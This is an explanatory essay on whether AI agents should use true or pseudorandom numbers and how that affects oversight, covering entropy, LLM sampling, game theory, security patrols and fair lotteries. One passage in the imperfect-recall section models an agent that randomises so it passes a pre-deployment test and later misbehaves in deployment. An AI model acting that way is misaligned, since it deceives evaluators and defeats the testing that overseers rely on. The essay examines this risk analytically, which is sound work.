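# Should AI agents have access to true randomness, and what would it cost oversight?

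## What counts as random, and where chance enters an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, running code, sending messages and approving payments. Some of these tasks call for choices that other people should not be able to predict. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and has an agent pick 50 for a full audit. If the agent follows a fixed rule, such as auditing everything above €10,000, suppliers will eventually notice and start billing €9,900. If it picks the 50 by chance, no supplier can tell which invoices are safe to pad.

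The company also has an overseer, a person or system that checks what the agent does and needs to confirm, perhaps weeks later, that it chose the invoices at random. A bug might have made the agent skip the same firm every month, or a supplier might have slipped an instruction into an invoice. Even then, the list of fifty invoice numbers would look much like a random one.

One option is to give AI agents a source of random numbers and accept that nobody, including the overseer, will know in advance what they do. Another is to build agents that act without chance, so that anyone with the same inputs can work out the result. It may also be possible to supply numbers that the suppliers cannot predict but the overseer can reproduce. Hardly anyone has framed the question this way for AI agents. Most of the relevant work comes from game theory, decision theory, cryptography and machine learning,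 and people in those fields do not all mean the same thing by "random".

### True randomness, seeds and entropy

True random numbers come from a physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit or a quantum measurement, and no stored value determines them. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists timing jitter and radioactive decay as usable processes.

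Raw physical bits are rarely good enough to use directly. According to Tampere University's *Entropy-producing components (advanced)*, a course text on hardware security, they may lean towards 0 or 1, or depend on earlier bits, so designers add a step that evens them out. One such method, from John von Neumann, takes the bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. If the circuit produces a 1 with probability 0.6, and each bit is independent of the last, then 01 and 10 each occur with probability 0.24, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The method loses about three quarters of the bits in this case. Heat and voltage can also change a circuit's behaviour over time, so standards require tests that run for as long as the device does.

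A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that looks random. It needs no physical process once it has the seed, which determines its entire output. The auditing agent could use one by giving each invoice the next number in the sequence and auditing the 50 invoices with the lowest numbers. Anyone with the seed, the algorithm and the list of invoices in its original order can repeat the calculation and get the same 50.

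Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the standard (Shannon) entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which gives exactly one bit for a fair coin flip. Cryptographers often prefer a stricter measure, min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely outcome. The two can differ a lot. For example, a source might produce the same number half the time and otherwise one of a million others, all equally likely. Its Shannon entropy is about 11 bits, but its min-entropy is only one bit, because an attacker who always guesses the most common number is right half the time. Barker and colleagues use min-entropy throughout.

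Pseudorandom numbers fall short of true random ones because no algorithm can add entropy to its input. An audit that picks 50 invoices out of 1,000 has about 2²⁸² possible selections. A 256-bit seed has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the pseudorandom audit can ever produce at most about one in 80 million of those selections. Measured by entropy alone, it is not a fair draw.

### Random to someone

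That shortfall matters only if somebody could exploit it. No supplier knows which selections are missing, and finding out would mean working through the seeds. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, builds the modern theory on this observation and contrasts it with two older accounts. Shannon's equates randomness with missing information, and Kolmogorov's equates it with the lack of any short description. Under both, stretching a short seed into a longer random string is impossible by definition. Under the modern theory, a sequence is pseudorandom if no efficient procedure can tell it from a truly random one, so stretching a seed can work.

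Goldreich illustrates this with a coin toss. Alice flips a fair coin and Bob guesses the result. If Bob has to guess before she flips, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is in the air, its motion already determines the outcome, but he cannot measure the motion and does no better. Instruments that record the motion exactly do not help if he cannot finish the calculation before the coin lands. His guesses improve only when the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations in time. The coin behaves the same way in every case, so whether its fall is random depends on what Bob knows and how fast he can calculate.

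A supplier trying to foresee the audit is in much the same position as Bob. He lacks both the seed and the computing power to find it by trying every possibility. The selection isn't random at all to the overseer, who has the seed. "Random" in this sense always means random to a particular observer. We can leave open the philosophical question of whether the universe contains any real chance. Wigderson (2014) raises it in *Randomness and Pseudorandomness* before asking which uses of coin tosses would survive without real chance, and Goldreich calls the question irrelevant for his purposes.

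Barker and colleagues put a figure on how well a generator should hide its origins. Suppose an attacker can carry out 2^w steps of computation and receives a sequence that came either from an ideal random source or from a generator of security strength s, meaning that breaking it should take about 2^s steps. The attacker's chance of naming the right source should then be no better than

1/2 + 2^(w − s − 1) + ε,

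where ε is at most 2⁻³². With s at 128, the lowest strength the standard allows, and an attacker who can manage 2¹⁰⁰ steps (roughly a million million million million million), the chance comes to about 0.500000002.

The guarantee holds only if some problems are hard. Goldreich notes that generators good enough for every efficient use exist if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. A physical source does not depend on this condition, which Tampere University counts as its advantage because no advance in mathematics can weaken the source. In practice, many generators in everyday software are not designed to meet this standard. The Mersenne Twister, long the default in Python, passes most statistical tests, yet anyone who sees 624 of its full outputs in a row can calculate all the later ones. In 1995 a technician named Ron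 Harris used his knowledge of how keno machines worked to try to cheat a casino out of hundreds of thousands of dollars. An audit that relied on a weak generator would be open to the same sort of attack, and suppliers who told each other who had been audited would be collecting its outputs.

With a sound generator and a secret seed, though, the company gives a supplier nothing to exploit, because pseudorandom numbers work as well as true random ones against an opponent who lacks the seed. The choice matters to the overseer because thermal noise has no seed that someone could store and hand over.

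### Where chance enters a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model involves chance even if nobody asks it to choose at random. The model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025), a study of how to verify that a provider is running a model as promised, divides the writing of each token into two stages. First the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Then a sampling algorithm uses the scores to choose one token.

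A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score ℓᵢ, its probability is exp(ℓᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(ℓⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 only three tokens have non-negligible probability, "approve" at 0.5, "audit" at 0.3 and "defer" at 0.2. Each token gets a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, so "approve" covers 0 to 0.5, "audit" covers 0.5 to 0.8, and "defer" covers the rest. The sampler draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it. If it draws 0.62, the agent writes "audit"; a draw of 0.31 would have given "approve". This choice has about 1.5 bits of entropy.

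Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the three probabilities to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and raising it to 2 flattens them to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the top-scoring token. Another common setting, top_p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. With top_p at 0.7, "approve" and "audit" together are enough to reach the threshold, so the sampler drops "defer" and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375.

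Most modern serving software draws tokens differently, using a method that Karvonen and colleagues describe for vLLM, a program that runs language models. The software adds separate random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly its assigned probability. In the example, the scores could be the logarithms of the probabilities, −0.69, −1.20 and −1.61. Noise of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 turns them into −0.59, −0.30 and −1.31, so "audit" is picked again.

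With either method, the noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, so a fixed seed makes the second stage deterministic. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, and an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, so one different draw near the start can lead it to run a different search, open a different file, and make a different decision.

Developers who rent a model over the internet have only partial control over how it samples its outputs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, describes a seed setting under which the company will "make a best effort to sample deterministically" but does not guarantee it. Anthropic tells developers using its model Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature, top_p and the related setting top_k. An overseer who wants to reproduce a model's choice may therefore depend on the company that runs it.

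Variation also comes from outside the sampler. Small rounding differences can shift the scores from one run to the next even when the prompt and seed stay the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this can happen when the server processes a request alongside other users' requests. The agent's inputs also change. For example, a web search returns different pages from one day to the next, the time changes, or a colleague corrects an invoice. None of this involves a random draw, but an overseer who kept no copy of the inputs will find the resulting behaviour as hard to reconstruct as if it did.

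Finally, an agent that can run code can request random numbers from the operating system or, on many processors, read them from a built-in hardware generator. The distinction between true and pseudorandom numbers is somewhat blurred here, because operating systems generally use unpredictable physical events to seed a pseudorandom generator and reseed it from time to time. Barker and colleagues associate the name "true random number generator" with designs that take in enough fresh physical entropy to match every bit of output.

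If an agent picks 50 invoices by writing down their numbers, the model's token probabilities determine which ones appear, and nothing makes those probabilities equal. If it instead runs code that draws them from a random number generator, every invoice has the same chance of being picked, provided the code is correct.

### Mixed strategies and matching pennies

In game theory, a pure strategy fixes one action for each situation. A mixed strategy gives each action a probability and picks one at random. Auditing every invoice above €10,000 is a pure strategy, while auditing 50 invoices chosen at random, each with an equal chance, is a mixed one. The game matching pennies shows why a player might need a mixed strategy.

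Mina and Otto each put down a penny, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. If the coins match, Mina takes Otto's penny, and if they differ, Otto takes hers. No pair of pure strategies is stable. If both plan to show heads, Otto would rather switch to tails. Mina would then switch to tails too, Otto would go back to heads, and the cycle would continue.

Now let Mina show heads with probability p and Otto with probability q. Their coins match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and Mina's average winnings per round work out to

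(2p − 1)(2q − 1) pennies.

Suppose Mina favours heads a little, with p = 0.6. Otto can always show tails, making q = 0, and she loses an average of 0.2 pennies a round. If she favours tails to the same degree, he can always show heads, and she loses the same amount. The first factor is zero only at p = 1/2, and then nothing Otto does affects the average. By the same reasoning about the second factor, Otto should choose q = 1/2. These two strategies form the game's only equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays the same.

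Flipping a coin protects Mina from losing on average, though her average winnings at the equilibrium are still zero. Playing heads and tails equally often is not enough to protect her. If she alternates them, Otto wins every round once he spots the pattern. He also wins every round if she uses a flawless pseudorandom generator and he has the seed. But she can safely tell him that she plays each side half the time, as long as he cannot predict the next draw.

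The company can be just as open with its suppliers. It can publish the fact that every invoice has a 1-in-20 chance of an audit. A supplier who pads a bill by €200 then keeps the money 19 times in 20, and on average loses by it whenever the penalty for being caught exceeds 19 times the gain, or €3,800. If he can predict the 50, the size of the penalty no longer matters, because he pads only the other 950. (The stakes are unequal here, so the right odds are no longer half and half, but the need for an unforeseeable draw is the same.)

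The overseer's ability to predict or check the agent's actions depends on where the random numbers come from and who holds the seed, and it can differ from the supplier's ability to predict them. The table assumes a sound generator, an overseer who has the agent's code and a record of its inputs, and software that gives identical results when rerun. The worst case for the company is a supplier who has stolen a seed that the overseer never received, because only the supplier could then predict the agent.

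| Source of the agent's choices | Who can predict them | Can the overseer recompute them afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| No randomness | Both, once the opponent has learned the rule | Yes |
| Seed kept secret from opponent and overseer | Neither | Only if the holder later gives up the seed |
| Seed shared with the overseer | Overseer only | Yes |
| Hardware source, with no log of the draws | Neither | No |

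## The case for giving agents a source of randomness

The auditing agent needs randomness because suppliers would learn any fixed rule and adjust their bills to avoid it. Game theorists have calculated how much randomising helps in that position, and police forces have applied the results. Randomness is also useful when there is no opponent. It lets identical copies of a program divide up work, helps an agent that has lost track of where it is, and offers a fair way to decide who gets something scarce. The requirements for the source of the random numbers depend on the use.

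### Opponents who learn the rule

A guard can watch one of two targets each night. An attacker gains nothing by raiding the guarded target. Raiding the unguarded one gains him 3 if it is the first target and 1 if it is the second. The guard's employer loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always stands at the first target, the attacker raids the second and the employer loses 1 a night. If the guard always stands at the second, the attacker raids the first and the employer loses 3. The employer therefore loses at least 1 a night if the guard's post is fixed.

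If the guard chooses at random each evening, standing at the first target with probability p, a raid on the first target brings the attacker 3(1 − p) on average and a raid on the second brings p. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the employer loses least when the two are equal, which happens at p = 3/4. Either raid then brings 0.75 on average, and the attacker can't do better even if he knows p.

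The odds have to be right, though. A guard who tosses a fair coin leaves the first target open half the time. An attacker who raids that target every night gains 1.5 on average, which is more than the employer would have lost with no randomness at all.

In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) observes it before acting. The guard is no worse off if the attacker learns the odds. When the two sides' interests conflict only in part, announcing the odds can help the leader. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with a small game in which the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

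| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both move at once, A is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects A and plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader can commit to B beforehand, the follower plays D and the leader gets 3. If she instead commits to tossing a fair coin between A and B, the follower averages 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so he plays D and the leader averages 3.5. She can raise the probability of A to 2/3 before the follower has a reason to switch to C, which increases her average to about 3.67.

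Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to compute the best mixed strategy for a leader to commit to. They also showed that when the leader faces several types of follower, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Commitment works only if the follower believes the leader's odds. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues assume that criminals learn these odds by watching patrols over a long period. They write that for a defender in that position "a deterministic policy is a liability", while a credible randomised one is an advantage.

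### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to decide which inbound roads would get a checkpoint, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. Before ARMOR, a checkpoint that was open one day would be closed the next, so anyone who had seen Monday's arrangement could work out Tuesday's.

Pita and colleagues give the example of three roads and two checkpoints. Roads A and B lead to valuable targets and road C does not. The program estimates what each type of attacker would gain or lose on each road, then computes the best odds for choosing each pair of roads, such as 70% for A and B and 15% for each of the other two pairs. It then draws one pair for the time slot and shows it to the officers. They can override it, for example if they have a tip about a particular road, but frequent overrides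 change the odds and bring back the patterns that the program was meant to remove. The program therefore warns them when they force an unlikely choice or forbid a likely one. This arrangement lets the people in charge see every draw before anyone acts on it, while keeping it hidden from the attacker.

Much of the benefit comes from the weighting. In the developers' model of a Friday at the airport, the police scored 1.37 with three dog units on ARMOR's schedule, but −1.47 with six units assigned to terminals with equal probability. Officers also made several arrests at the program's checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons in by car, though Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

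Somewhat better field evidence comes from the Los Angeles metro. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, an interview published by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, one of ARMOR's developers describes 21 days of ticket patrols. Officers following game-theoretic schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than officers following evenly weighted random schedules, even though the second group could also use live intelligence. In another test, outside evaluators who did not know where each schedule came from preferred the program's plan for 90 officers to one that human schedulers had spent almost a day on.

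Tambe co-founded a company in this business. The trial of ticket patrols compared one random schedule with another, so it supports choosing the odds carefully more than it supports randomising in the first place. Tambe also mentions simulations that bear more closely on whether to randomise at all. In them, an attacking program learned the patterns in a schedule and exploited them, and schedules built with human planners' methods did worse than game-theoretic ones. Ordóñez and colleagues add that people asked to behave randomly slip into patterns.

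### What the guard has to keep secret

An attacker gains nothing by learning the guard's odds, but he gains a lot by learning tonight's draw. If p is 3/4 and he knows each night's draw, he raids the second target three nights in four and the first on the remaining night, for an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general result for a defender who chooses which connections in a computer network to monitor. If the attacker sees the draw before choosing a route, the defender's result is an average of the results of fixed choices, so randomizing can't do better than the best fixed choice.

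Suppose the leak is only partial, so the attacker learns the draw on a fraction f of nights. At p = 3/4, the employer's average loss is 0.75 + 0.75f, which reaches 1 when f is one third. If leaks are more frequent than that, no choice of p does better than leaving the guard at the first target every night.

As with the audit, a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed is enough. Under the limit that Barker and colleagues set, an attacker who can run 2¹⁰⁰ steps of computation would gain at most about 0.00000001 more a night against even the weakest permitted generator than against true random draws. A stolen seed is far more dangerous because it immediately raises the attacker's gain from 0.75 to 1.5.

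### Identical copies

Suppose a company starts two copies of its auditing agent and sends both the same message, asking them to check invoices from the northern and southern regions, with each copy taking one region. The copies run the same program on the same input, so any fixed rule that makes one choose the northern region makes the other choose it too.

If each copy tosses a fair coin to choose a region, the two copies choose different regions half the time. When they choose the same one, both can see it and toss again. They need two rounds on average, and the chance that they still haven't separated after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

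Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that this difficulty is unavoidable in a wide class of networks. Itai and Rodeh retell her argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, using four identical processors connected in a ring that must choose one of themselves as leader. If each processor starts in the same state as the one opposite it, the two receive matching messages at every step and move to matching states, so they never come to differ. If one decides that it is the leader, the opposite one does too, so the procedure either ends with two leaders or never ends.

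Itai and Rodeh solve this by giving each processor its own random number generator. All the processors start out active. In each phase, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still active, and each candidate sends a message around the ring to announce its candidacy. A sole candidate becomes leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase, and if there are none, all the active processors try again. With two processors, this takes two phases on average, and the average levels off at only about 2.44 as the ring grows.

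No opponent is involved here, so the draws can be public, but they must differ between copies. Two copies with the same seed will make the same draws and clash forever. This could happen if somebody duplicates an agent together with its saved state. Different seeds solve the problem. Serial numbers also solve it, without any randomness, as Itai and Rodeh note, because the processor with the highest number becomes leader. A company that launches its own copies can easily number them.

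The argument for randomness is stronger when nobody can hand out numbers or seeds, for instance when two firms independently deploy the same agent and the copies meet. A deterministic program can't make itself behave differently from an exact copy in the same circumstances. The difference has to come from outside the program, and thermal noise can provide it because the noise differs between two circuits even when they run the same software.

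Copies can also have a reason to differ when they never meet. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones and cannot contact its operator until the end of the day. The operator wants to learn which content people like. If every phone followed the same fixed rule, they would all show the same thing and the operator would learn very little, so each phone should choose at random. The paper treats the phones as one agent that keeps forgetting, because no phone knows what the others have just done.

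### Agents that cannot tell where they are

Forgetting can make randomness useful even to an agent acting alone. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example, the absent-minded driver. A man in a bar plans his drive home. His house is off the second exit of the highway (payoff 4). The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and if he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

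A fixed plan has to give the same instruction at both exits. "Leave" earns him 0 and "continue" earns him 1, so no fixed plan takes him home. If he instead continues with probability p, drawing afresh at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin brings 1.25. The best choice is p = 2/3, which brings 4/3, a third more than the best fixed plan.

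The gain comes from the squared term. In most decision problems the payoff is a straight-line function of each probability, so it is highest where that probability is 0 or 1. The driver's p enters twice because he faces the same choice twice without knowing it, and the resulting curve peaks between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with showing in 1957 that randomising at each decision can strictly help only if a person may pass through the same situation twice without being able to tell the visits apart, so ordinary forgetfulness isn't enough.

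The size of the gain varies. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a version with three exits. Only the third is worth taking, with a payoff of 10, and driving past all three gives 1, as before. The best random plan continues about 74% of the time and earns roughly 1.83. In larger problems, finding the best odds is NP-hard, and a commercial solver the researchers tried could handle only tiny cases.

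The example became famous for a puzzle about what the driver should think once he is on the road. Under the 2/3 plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at any given exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he then works out the best p again with that belief, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein considered this a paradox, since he has learned nothing unexpected. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the considerations when planning and when on the road differ but do not conflict.

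A calculation supports them. The driver can change what he does only at the exit in front of him. Suppose he continues here with probability q and follows the 2/3 plan at the other exit. If this is the first exit, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 and leaving is worth 0. If it is the second, continuing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 4. With a 0.6 probability of being at the first exit and 0.4 of being at the second, his expected payoff is 0.6 × 2q + 0.4 × (4 − 3q). This equals 1.6 for every q, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

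### Why an AI agent would forget

The driver example can apply to AI agents even though computers have plenty of memory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers often have reasons to make agents forget. One of its examples is a driving assistant that has to judge how skilled the person at the wheel is but may not store information about individuals. Another reason is testing, since a developer who tries out an agent in a simulation wants it to be unable to tell the simulation from the real world, which includes not remembering whether it has been tested already.

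Randomness may then help the agent but harm the developer. Suppose an agent has to pass one test before deployment and can't tell the test from deployment. If it misbehaves in the test, the developer rejects it and its payoff is 0. Its payoff is 4 if it passes and then misbehaves in deployment, and 1 if it behaves well throughout. This is the driver's problem with misbehaviour in place of the exit. Without randomness, the agent does best to behave well every time, because an agent that always misbehaves would fail the test. With a random source, its best plan is to behave well with probability 2/3 at each stage, which gives it a 2/9 chance of passing the test and then misbehaving in deployment.

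Where nothing forbids it, memory is also a much better remedy than chance. A driver who could count exits would get 4 every time.

The driver has no opponent, so his draws need not be secret, but he needs a new one at each exit. Tossing a coin once in the bar and following the result at every exit doesn't help, because it only mixes a plan worth 0 with a plan worth 1. A pseudorandom generator that restarts from the same seed at each exit doesn't help either, because it gives the same result every time. A generator that continues from where it stopped does work, but its stored position amounts to a count of the exits already passed. If the driver could pick the seed, he could choose one whose first number means "continue" and whose second means "leave", and so get home. A hardware source avoids this complication because it stores no position.

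Other forgetful agents instead need their random choices to match. Tewolde and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a footballer taking a penalty who chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree, and the goalkeeper is trying to guess the side. If she tossed a coin independently for each choice, the two would disagree half the time. A single toss for both would make them agree without making the side predictable, but the authors exclude it from their analysis because it "would imply a form of memory". A secret seed shared between the two choices would give her that single toss.

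### Keys and passwords

Agents that open accounts or encrypt files need keys and passwords that nobody can guess. A fixed rule for producing them fails once an attacker obtains the program, since he can run it himself. Adding an input he can narrow down doesn't help much. If an agent derives a key from the time in seconds and the attacker knows the day, he has only 86,400 candidates to try. Guessing a key drawn uniformly from 2¹²⁸ possibilities would take him about five billion billion years on average at a trillion guesses a second.

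The need for physical randomness is hardest to avoid here, though little of it is needed, because a generator can stretch one good seed into any number of keys. But a generator can't make a guessable seed unguessable. If the seed came from another generator, that generator also had a seed, so the chain has to begin with an event that the attacker could neither observe nor calculate, such as noise in a circuit or a person rolling dice. The same holds for the guard's secret seed.

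The agent does not need access to that event, because it can ask the operating system or a key-management service for a finished key. Requesting a key is also safer than letting the language model make up a password.

### Fair lotteries

There is also a case for randomness when an agent has no opponent to outwit. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, consider systems that rank people for job interviews, medical treatment or benefits and give the places to those ranked highest. They build on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, something a person is owed as a matter of fairness. Broome holds that when there are more claims than places, a stronger claim should bring a better chance but should not cancel weaker claims. He therefore proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. Those who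 lose have at least had a chance, which he regards as the next best thing to receiving the good.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney and would have survival probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 if they received it. A ranking always gives it to the first patient. A lottery weighted by those figures gives the first a 51% chance and the second a 49% chance, which lowers the average probability that the recipient survives from 0.51 to 0.5002. That seems a small loss for giving some weight to a claim that is almost as strong. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that when claims are very unequal, a weighted lottery can itself produce great unfairness. Jain and colleagues adapt the objection to patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, where a win for the second patient would be hard to defend.

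The average loss is the same in both cases. The lottery between 0.99 and 0.01 gives a survival probability of 0.9802, again 0.0098 below what a ranking achieves. Hooker's objection must therefore rest on how much stronger the loser's claim was, not on the average loss. Jain and colleagues respond by limiting the lottery to people near the cut-off. The strongest claims win outright, and the weakest get nothing.

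Their other argument is that the rankings are uncertain. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records, selecting the quarter of people most likely to remain out of work for a year or more. They trained 11 versions of the same model on different samples of the data. People selected by all 11 versions got a place, and people selected by only some entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had selected them. For one type of model (random forests), the lottery decided 32% of the places, and the share of selected people who did stay unemployed for at least a year fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. Someone who thinks that only outcomes matter could accept a drop that small, though it comes from one dataset and might be larger elsewhere.

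Lotteries may matter more when many organisations rely on the same ranking. Jain and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring vendor. If five employers interview the top quarter of one shared list, all five reject a candidate just below the line. If each employer instead ran an independent lottery that gave her a 25% chance of an interview, the probability that all five would reject her is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Jain and colleagues do not extend the argument to criminal trials, where a court should judge each defendant separately and not against others competing for a limited number of acquittals.

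A pseudorandom generator can run such a lottery if nobody with an interest in the result can predict or choose the draw. The person most likely to cheat may be the one running it. An official who wants to favour an applicant with a 25% chance can keep trying seeds until one selects that applicant, which takes about four attempts on average. Someone therefore has to fix the seed before the official can see which applicants it would select. The five employers must also use different seeds, because if they all ran the same list through the same generator with the same seed, they would again reject the same people.

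## The case for agents that act without randomness

Most of an agent's decisions involve neither a lottery nor an opponent. For example, when an agent works out which of two explanations fits an unpaid bill, nobody gains by predicting its answer. A short proof shows that randomness can't improve such a decision.

### The averaging argument

Suppose the auditing agent can audit a puzzling invoice, approve it or defer it. Each action has an expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by how likely they are. Say these are 10 for auditing, 7 for approving and 2 for deferring. An agent that always audits has an expected utility of 10, while one that audits with probability 0.5, approves with probability 0.3 and defers with probability 0.2 has an expected utility of 5 + 2.1 + 0.4 = 7.5.

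In general, if action i has expected utility Uᵢ and the agent takes it with probability pᵢ, the mixture is worth

p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + … + pₙUₙ.

The expected utility of choosing an action at random is a weighted average of the utilities of the possible actions, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Some single action therefore does at least as well as randomizing. Randomizing matches the best single action only when every action the agent might take ties for best, and the agent then loses nothing by always taking the first one on the list.

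The same reasoning applies to whole programs. A randomised program reads a string of random bits, and fixing that string makes the program deterministic. The randomised program's expected performance is the average over all possible strings, so at least one fixed string does at least as well as drawing new bits for each run. The proof does not provide a method for finding that string.

The argument also requires that the utilities stay the same whatever probabilities the agent chooses. Much of the debate about randomness is about that condition.

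### Worse than random

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that adding randomness improves a method only if some step of it was already doing worse than random. Anyone who can see that should be able to use the same knowledge to write a better method without randomness.

His main example is a lock with four positions and 20 numbers for each, which makes 160,000 combinations. A program that repeatedly enters 0-0-0-0 will probably never open it, while one that enters random combinations eventually will. The improvement comes from knowing that a combination that has failed once will fail again, not from the randomness itself. The random program uses only part of that knowledge, since it can repeat combinations. It needs 160,000 tries on average and has a 37% chance of still being locked out after that many. A program that goes through the combinations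 in order needs about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000.

Trying combinations in order can also be a poor choice. Some combination locks accept any number within two of the right one, so trying neighbouring numbers wastes effort, and random guesses will usually do better. Trying every fifth number is better still, because it cuts the list from 125,000 combinations to 1,000 on a three-number lock with 50 dial positions.

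In a second example, a small neural network trained on 70 blue cards and 30 red ones predicts blue with 90% probability because it adjusts too far after each card. Its programmer shuffles random cards into the training data until the prediction drops to 70%, and wrongly concludes that the network needed noise. The noise offsets the fault, but it also hides any pattern in the order of the cards, such as seven blues followed by three reds.

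The post also discusses the choice between true and pseudorandom numbers. Many search programs improve a solution step by step, choosing among small changes with probabilities such as 80%, 10%, 9% and 1%. If the search goes badly, the programmer adjusts those probabilities rather than switching to true randomness, because a decent pseudorandom generator works as well for search as a thermal noise source. An agent that uses such a generator with a fixed, published seed still counts as non-random, because anyone can work out its choices in advance.

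Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. Randomness can stop an intelligent opponent from exploiting a pattern, and using it can take less work than finding the better rule.

### An algorithm that seems to gain from chance

*The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008) examines a harder case, a standard algorithm with a proof that randomness improves it. The algorithm takes advice from n experts, each of whom answers yes or no in every round. All the experts start with a weight of 1. The algorithm gives the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

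Whenever the program makes a mistake, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most n(3/4)ᴹ. If the best expert has made m mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which can't be more than the total. Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

Suppose the program instead answers at random, saying yes with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by experts who say yes. By a similar proof, its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, where m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes and n is the number of experts. With 16 experts, the best of whom makes 10 mistakes, the limit falls from about 34 mistakes to about 19 expected mistakes.

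Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the two limits to the opponents the proofs assume. The first proof covers an opponent that can predict every answer and picks each case to do the most damage, while the second covers one that knows everything about the program except its random draws. If the opponent also had the random bits, the program would make the same predictions, but the better limit would no longer hold. So randomness does not make the predictions themselves any better, and Yudkowsky expects the fixed version to make fewer mistakes on ordinary problems, where no opponent is anticipating its answers. For example, if 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, always betting on blue is right 70% of the time, while betting on blue at random 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time.

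He adds that a smaller upper limit on the randomised program's mistakes doesn't prove it performs better, because someone might later find a tighter limit for the fixed version. Against a hostile environment, though, the randomised program does have an advantage. Suppose there are two experts, one who always says yes and one who always says no. An environment that foresees the fixed program's answers can make it wrong in all of 100 rounds, even though one of the experts will have been right in at least 50. The randomised program's expected mistakes stay below 71 as long as the environment can't foresee its random draws.

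### Aaronson's reply

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, objected in the discussion under the post. He accepted the averaging argument when the probabilities of the inputs are known. But a programmer often doesn't know them and wants a program that works on every input, and in that case randomness can save an enormous amount of work.

His first example was a string of n bits in which either a third or two thirds are ones. A deterministic program may have to read 2n/3 + 1 bits to be sure which, while a random sample of fixed size gives the right answer with high probability however long the string is. Other readers complained that he was comparing certainty with near-certainty. He then changed the example so that exactly a quarter of the bits are ones, all in the same half of the string, and the program has to say which half.

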